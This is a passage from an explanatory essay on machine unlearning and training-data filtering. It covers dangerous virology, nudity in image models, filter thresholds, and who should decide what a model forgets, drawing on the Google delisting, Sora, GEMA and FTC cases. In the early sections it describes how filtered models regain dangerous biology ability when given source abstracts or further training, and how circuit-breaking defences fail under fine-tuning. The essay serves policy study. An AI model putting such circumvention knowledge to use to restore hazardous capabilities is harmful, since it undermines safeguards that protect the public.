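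O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction that may reconcile these findings. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, so a developer can filter it out. Rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request needs no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any part of the data. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into producing toxic text. The distinction is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that filtering works better for virology than for insults.

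### The almost-general-purpose computer

Bogen and colleagues raise a broader objection to the idea of a model that can do "everything but X". They take it from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who heard at a Washington conference in 2002 that politicians had come to see the general-purpose computer as a threat. Felten replied in a Princeton CITP blog post, *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, which Boing Boing shared in *Turing-complete is not a crime* (2002). He argued that a designer can only build either a machine that does everything other computers can do or a special-purpose device that does a tiny fraction of it. Felten asked his readers for a non-technical explanation, and Princeton CITP published his favorite, by Arnold Kling, as "The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Language".

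Bogen and colleagues apply the argument to AI with the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can't do much besides make toast. A generative model is useful because it combines what it has learned in new ways, but that ability also lets it produce things its developer wanted to exclude.

Felten's argument relies on the mathematical fact that any computer able to run arbitrary programs can imitate any other, but this doesn't apply to knowledge. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues read, reason and answer general questions normally but have very little knowledge of dangerous biology, so a model's knowledge can be almost general-purpose.

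The objection is much stronger when a model is given the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers also trained the model further. Many models can now search the web, so users may not have to find the text themselves.

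O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find a dangerous paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is true for an expert, but a beginner may need the model to explain the paper, which is the kind of help Bogen and colleagues worry about. Felten's objection therefore means that unlearning can't guarantee to prevent misuse, but it could still make misuse slower and less likely.

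### Different access for different users

A company that runs its own model can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the filtered model consult a database of the excluded papers when it answers trusted researchers. Everyone else would use the same model without the database.

Li and colleagues propose offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved security experts and virologists. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another technique, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the parameters during training. The developer can then remove that part to make a second model without the ability.

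All these arrangements depend on checking who the users are and what they want. A large university can easily vouch for its virologists, but an independent researcher or a doctor in a poor country may have nobody to do so. A single leak of the full model could also defeat these arrangements, because nobody could control who used the leaked copy.

### Nudity

The case for removing nudity from an image model is that people could otherwise use the model to make fake intimate pictures of real people and sexual pictures of children. Bogen and colleagues count images of child sexual abuse among the few kinds of training data that a developer may have to remove whatever else it does. Deleting those images is not enough, because a model that can draw children and naked adults may be able to combine the two. Blocking only that combination and leaving nudity in the model is therefore risky, especially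 once the parameters are public and users can train the model further.

A charity, however, may need pictures that show how to examine a breast for lumps. Dermatologists need to show a rash on different skin colours and on every part of the body. Sex education requires accurate anatomy, and art students have learned to draw from nude models for centuries. A classifier that looks for bare skin may treat all of these as pornography, and an erasure method that targets the word "nudity" doesn't distinguish them from pornography either.

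Gandikota and colleagues found that stronger erasure of nudity also did much more damage to pictures of ordinary objects, and Moon and colleagues found heavy losses among words close to unsafe content. Neither study tested whether the model could still produce a correct medical illustration or a convincing life drawing, the uses most likely to suffer.

Filtering the training data can also cause problems. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on pictures that had passed a strict filter for adult content. Two weeks later it released version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining that the strict one had also removed many ordinary pictures of people and made realistic people harder to generate. This is better evidence that careless filtering does harm than that a model needs nude pictures in its training data, since a better classifier might have kept the pictures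 of clothed people.

These facts favour different answers for different products. For a general-purpose generator whose parameters are public, leaving sexual images out of the training data seems justified, even at some cost to artists, because the developer can't withdraw the model once people misuse it. A company that runs its model on its own computers can allow more. It could block sexual images for everyone, permit classical sculpture, and offer anatomical illustration to medical publishers through a separate model.

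### What should decide the choice

Severity is the main reason to treat the two cases differently. A deliberately released virus could kill millions of people, so even a small reduction in the risk might justify refusing many legitimate questions. A fake intimate picture can do lasting damage to one person. That harm is smaller, but it happens much more often because such pictures are far easier to make.

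It matters whether the decision can be reversed, as well as whether the harm can. A company can loosen an overly strict filter on its own website the same day. Adding knowledge that was left out of the training data takes more training, and nobody can recall published parameters from everyone who has downloaded them. It therefore makes sense for a developer who is unsure to be stricter with a public release than with a hosted service.

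Removing information from a model protects fewer people if the same information is in any library. It still protects some, because a model can find, select and explain the information for an attacker. The case for removal is stronger when legitimate users have good alternatives. An art student can hire a life model or visit a museum, but a small clinic may have no other affordable source of illustrations that match its patients' skin.

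Like a filter for Spider-Man, a nudity filter has to recognise what it blocks. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves to a tool so that it could find and remove the same pictures elsewhere on the platform.

Historical memory is another reason to keep a model's ability to recognise a concept. In 2016, Facebook removed the 1972 photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, then restored it after widespread protests. A model that describes pictures for blind people should be able to say what that photograph shows, and a language model should be able to explain the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground. Neither task requires the ability to produce a new picture of the girl or a recipe for sarin. Historical memory is a weak argument for keeping the ability to generate such material, because an invented photograph of an atrocity is not evidence and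 could make people doubt the real ones.

### How the settings express these judgements

A developer eventually has to turn such judgements into numbers. Suppose that a classifier gives each training document a probability p of teaching something dangerous. Let H be the harm from keeping a dangerous document and B the loss from deleting a harmless one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of pH, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The developer should therefore delete it if

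p > B / (B + H).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping a dangerous document is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 0.01. The developer would then delete a batch of 100 virology lectures even if it expected only two of them to be dangerous.

Rathi and Radford set their threshold to maximise F1, a standard score that counts missing a medical token and wrongly removing a non-medical one as equally bad. That is reasonable for an experiment on medicine, but in a filter for pandemic viruses it would treat losing a harmless sentence as being as bad as keeping a dangerous one. Glarou and Jaggi's method has a similar setting, the strength of suppression, which they lowered from 5 to 3 for their largest model to limit the loss of general ability.

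The weight λ in Feng and colleagues' formula expresses how much the target's neighbours matter. Published weights are hard to interpret, though, because each method measures forgetting on its own scale. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* lists trade-off weights from 0.01 to 11 for eight unlearning methods, but these can't be compared directly to see how much each method prioritises one side of the trade-off.

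Limits on the results are easier for outsiders to judge. Xu and colleagues propose that a developer declare three limits before testing: how much of the target may remain, how useful the model must still be, and how much other content may change. A model passes only if it meets all three. Suppose a developer allows a score of up to 31% on WMDP's biology questions and a loss of up to two points on MMLU. After Li and colleagues' unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% and lost 1.5 points, so it would meet both limits. The larger Yi-34B scored 30.9% but lost 3.9 points, so it would meet only the first. If the third limit protected introductory virology, Zephyr-7B would probably fail as well.

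## Who should decide what a model forgets?

The threshold B / (B + H), where B is the loss from a wrong deletion and H is the harm from a missed one, applies to other targets besides dangerous documents, but people will disagree about both values. If a painter thinks that leaving one of her pictures in the data is nine times as bad as losing someone else's, the developer should delete every picture with more than a 10% chance of being hers. A book designer who uses the model every day might reverse the weights and delete only above 90%. Both count mainly their own losses, as do the other parties that could decide.

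| Who decides | What they know | What they want | What they tend to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person or rights holder | The harm, and what they agreed to | Control, payment or both | How much of other people's material the request would affect |
| The developer | How the model behaves and what a change would break | A popular product and few lawsuits | The interests of people who aren't customers |
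| Courts and regulators | The law and the evidence in front of them | A remedy they can enforce | What is technically possible, and cases that nobody brings |
| Users | What the model is useful for | Few refusals | Harm to people they will never meet |
| The wider public | What a society needs to remember and discuss | Fair rules that apply to everyone | The details of a particular case |

### Google's record since 2014

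Search engines have the most experience with such requests. Europeans have been able to ask them to delist pages since the Costeja ruling in May 2014, and the search engine makes the first decision. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports 1,728,375 requests up to 16 February 2025, covering about 6.8 million web addresses. Google had decided on 5.9 million of these addresses and delisted 51.3% of those.

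Google's staff review every delisting request by hand. They consider whether it is valid, who is asking, what the page contains and who published it. They refused to delist 11 pages about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice, but agreed to delist a 2003 news article about a Croatian family's living conditions.

*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of requested web addresses that Google delisted ranged from 3% for political platforms to 100% for medical status, which seems about right. The share also ranged from 25% to 53% by country, but this is harder to judge because people asked for different things. Requesters in Italy and the United Kingdom were three times as likely to target news sites as those in France and Germany, who often wanted social media and directory pages delisted.

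Critics question whether a private company should weigh privacy against the public's interest in lawful and often truthful information. Eighty academics signed a letter calling for more data on how Google makes these decisions. Bertram and colleagues, who all worked for Google, supplied some of that data. To protect the requesters, they withheld the individual pages and the reasons for each decision, so outsiders can't check the decisions. The publisher of a page has no formal role in the process. In 2020, Sweden's data protection authority fined Google partly for telling website owners which pages it had delisted.

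A developer would find the job harder than Google does, because it has to judge everything a model might say about someone, while Google's reviewer can read the page in question. Google can also restore the link if the decision turns out to be wrong, but a developer that changes the model's parameters may not be able to undo the damage.

### What the people who ask want

The person or company affected knows most about the harm, but may ask for unlearning when they want something else, such as payment or credit. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, has sued two AI companies over songs in their models. After winning the second case, it repeated in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that AI companies need licences and must pay. It had already launched a licensed dataset of around 178,000 sound files, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. For GEMA, the right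 to have songs removed is partly a way to negotiate a price. At the meeting that Gray and Smith describe, one expert suggested considering alternatives to unlearning, such as paying or crediting people for their data. If that would satisfy the requester, unlearning makes the model worse unnecessarily.

Money can't resolve other people's objections. Zelda Williams asked the public to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams, and a licence fee would not have helped her.

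Requesters also misjudge what to target, because they can't see what the model has learned. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a request that listed facts the model had never learned damaged the model's knowledge of other people.

### Sora's changing permissions

Developers have better information about the model, but they can change their rules quickly. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app on 30 September 2025, it expected studios to opt out if they didn't want their characters in it. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios were warning clients to opt out. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders control closer to an opt-in, so that they could specify how users could use their characters, "including not at all".

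OpenAI set a different default for the dead than for the living, and Sora users could make videos of many historical figures without asking anybody. For three weeks, fake videos circulated of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and making racist remarks. OpenAI then blocked his likeness after his estate complained, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said their families should ultimately have control. CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) quotes the company's offer to let other estates request the same. This was still an opt-out, and it didn't protect dead people who had no organised estate.

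OpenAI later announced a deal with Disney to license more than 200 characters for AI video. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in March 2026 to discontinue Sora, and that the deal ended before any money changed hands. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the planned closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for developers' access. In six months, the rules for Disney's characters had gone from an opt-out to a promised opt-in and then an announced licence, before OpenAI decided to close the product.

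An opt-in protects rights holders who never make a request, but it also blocks characters whose owners nobody can find. An opt-in seems better for realistic videos of people, since a convincing fake can harm someone before they hear of it.

### A court order over nine songs

Courts hear both sides and can make a developer act against its own interests. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court found that the models contained copies of the lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models output them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Some of the evidence was slight. The passages mentioned in TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* range from 15 to just over 70 words.

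The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in their answers, so OpenAI must both remove and suppress them. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised how hard it is to remove data from a trained model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The court also refused OpenAI a grace period, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction*.

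After the ruling, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, who wrote the TechnoLlama article, asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of one of the songs, and it refused. Refusing keeps the lyrics out of the answers, but by the court's reasoning, the model may still contain a copy of the song. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the ban on storage as limited to infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI could perhaps comply by running the same model elsewhere. The summary lists the case as pending before a higher court in Munich.

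The same court ruled against the music generator Suno. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) forbids Suno from copying five songs and the refrain of a sixth for training in the United States, storing them in its models in Germany, or offering a model containing them there. Suno can still appeal.

The judgment also bears on how much of a target may remain. For one song, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the same prompt 176 times. The court held that even one infringing result in 176 would have a significant effect on the market, because the service had about 2.2 million visitors in a month. That rate is less than 0.6%, so a developer that had declared a tolerance of 1% could meet that limit and still lose in court.

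Courts are less good at considering people who aren't part of the case. Suno argued that a ban would deprive creative professionals of useful tools, and the court replied that other companies could supply those tools. That may be true for six hit songs, but Suno was defending its own business, and no separate party represented users. The rulings also cover only the songs in dispute. A songwriter without an organisation like GEMA would have to find the money to sue.

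### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided having to define what a model should forget by ordering companies to delete whole models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which had trained face recognition on its users' pictures and kept pictures from people who had closed their accounts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the FTC sees an algorithm as a product of its data, so deleting only the data would let the company keep the benefit.

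The FTC's order against Everalbum covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data. The company had 90 days to delete them and later confirmed that it had, according to Mintz (2024). The FTC used the same remedy against WW and Kurbo, Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

This works well when a company built a model mainly from data it should not have had, but much less well for a general image model. Read literally, "in part" would cover a model trained on billions of photographs if just one was collected unlawfully, and everyone who uses the model would lose it because of that photograph.

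The FTC's approach also depends on who runs it. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that in December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against the AI writing service Rytr, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation. Although that order concerned fake product reviews and not the deletion of a model, its reversal shows how quickly a regulator can change its position, and a deleted model would be harder to restore than a cancelled order.

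### Users and the wider public

Users know about legitimate uses that a studio or a judge may never think of. They notice refusals but rarely see the harm these prevent. The Suno judgment mentions YouTube tutorials that teach people to make AI covers of famous songs, including one that promises to help them make money from the covers. CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) quotes the law professor Mark Lemley on why Taylor Swift would not want videos of herself "purporting to say things she doesn't say". A fan who makes such a video may see it as a tribute.

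The public's interest differs from that of users. Most people will never make a video of Martin Luther King, but they have an interest in whether filmmakers and teachers can portray him. The makers of the 2014 film *Selma* had to write new speeches for him because his estate had licensed the originals to another studio. If an estate also controlled every AI depiction, it could block a respectful reconstruction of a march as easily as a video with a racist joke.

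Authority should therefore be divided according to who else has a stake in the target. Hanna Lind, the nurse with MS, should have the final say over whether a model forgets her diagnosis, because hardly anyone else has a legitimate interest in it. King's estate should be able to block realistic videos that humiliate him, but a public rule should protect history and satire. Virology has no rights holder to ask, and a public authority is better placed than a single company to decide how much of it a model may teach.

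### Checking a request before acting on it

Whoever decides will receive false requests. Google requires evidence of identity to stop people from impersonating others, and it removed automated spam requests from its figures in 2017, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*. In 2023, Google also sued a group that it accused of using false copyright claims to get more than 100,000 of its competitors' web addresses removed from search results.

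A fraudulent unlearning request can do more damage than a fraudulent delisting request. If the requester supplies the forget set, the developer trains the model on a stranger's file. Li and colleagues warn that the file could contain other people's data, in which case the model would forget someone who never asked to be forgotten. An attacker could also design a harmless-looking file that makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Even when a request gives only a name, the developer has to confirm who sent it.

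Some requesters are honest about who they are, but granting their requests would hide information the public needs. In the first five years of delisting, politicians and government officials asked Google to remove 65,933 URLs from its search results. A reader can still find a delisted page through another search, but a model that has forgotten a minister's corruption trial may give a fluent biography that omits it, and the reader will have no reason to look further.

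People with equally genuine claims can also disagree. In the Suno case, GEMA's claim for two of the songs, "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", rested on permission from two of their three composers. That was enough to stop Suno from using the songs, but the court's orders on damages covered only the other four works. Under this approach, one co-author may be able to force a removal that another does not want. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal, alleging that the record companies granted AI licences without informing or paying the musicians who play on the recordings. A developer that asks only the record company may therefore have asked the wrong party, or only one of several with a claim.

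A victim of harassment may not be able to wait for careful checks. The developer could block the output first, as the EDPB's draft suggests for sensitive data, then check the request and hear objections before changing the parameters.

### Who could hear an appeal

If Google refuses a request, the person can go to a data protection authority or a court. In one of Google's examples, Austria's authority asked it to delist 12 pages on behalf of a former student, and Google agreed. People who object to a successful request have no comparable way to challenge it. When a model unlearns something, there may not even be a publisher to complain, because no particular page has disappeared.

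An appeal body for unlearning would need to hear from both the people who request removals and the people who object to them, such as a biographer or librarian who finds that a model can no longer supply some information. It would also need confidential access to the original request. Data protection authorities could hear appeals about private facts, but they have little experience with parody or dangerous biology. Courts can handle all of these, but slowly and at great expense.

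Social media offers two other arrangements. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, can overrule the company on individual posts, but it hears only a tiny share of the disputes. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms take moderation decisions to certified outside bodies. These bodies can handle more cases, but their decisions don't bind the platform. A system like the EU's would suit routine disputes about a filter. A binding decision seems worth the extra time when a developer plans to remove knowledge permanently.

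### Publishing the rules and asking the public

None of this works unless people can find out what a model is supposed to have forgotten. Feng and colleagues' three-part specification and Xu and colleagues' declared limits were proposals for researchers, but developers could publish the same information about their products.

Experience with takedown notices suggests that publishing removal requests helps people find false ones. The Lumen database, a research project at Harvard, collects notices that companies such as Google share with it, and researchers and journalists have used it to expose false copyright claims. However, a public entry about a private person's request could reveal the information that person wanted removed. A developer could publish its general rules, the number of requests and some anonymous examples, as Google does, and show the full entries only to an independent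 auditor.

Publishing a rule lets people criticise it but doesn't give them a part in writing it. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's principles performed about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

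The experiment shows that a developer can turn public opinion into training rules without ruining the model. It is weaker evidence for decisions about unlearning, because the organisers built the rules from statements with broad agreement. Unlearning raises questions that divide people, such as whether a model may draw a sleeping Spider-Man for an unlicensed T-shirt. A smaller panel that hears from artists, users and lawyers before voting might handle these questions better, though people whom the majority dislikes would still need a court to protect them.

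### When anyone can change the model

All these arrangements assume that somebody controls the model, which isn't the case for Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its parameters. In September 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that users had put the name of the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski into prompts about 93,000 times, far more often than Picasso's. In version 2.0, which Stability AI released that November, adding his name to a prompt had little effect.

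Many users accused Stability AI of removing artists, but its chief executive denied having filtered them out. The company had replaced OpenAI's text encoder with a new one, which apparently associated Rutkowski's name with his style much less strongly. This technical decision had roughly the effect an artist might have asked for, but no one had consulted Rutkowski or the users about it.

Stability AI also agreed to let artists opt out of the training data for a later version, and by March 2023 artists had withdrawn about 80 million images. Such an opt-out is a sample-level request, even if the artist wants the model to lose the style. It binds only the company that agreed to it. Rutkowski had publicly objected to imitations of his style, but in 2023 a user trained a small add-on file on his style and published it for others to use with a newer version of Stable Diffusion.

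The next decision falls to the websites that share such files. In May 2025, the popular site Civitai banned add-ons that imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Companies that process card payments had achieved what neither the people depicted nor the developers of the original models could. But users copied more than 5,000 of the files to another site, Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

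Developers of open-weight models can effectively decide what a model forgets only before release, when most of the people affected don't yet know that it exists. A developer could publish its proposed list of unlearning targets some weeks before release and invite objections. Anyone who hears about the model later will have to persuade each website that hosts it to take it down, and can do nothing about copies on private computers.
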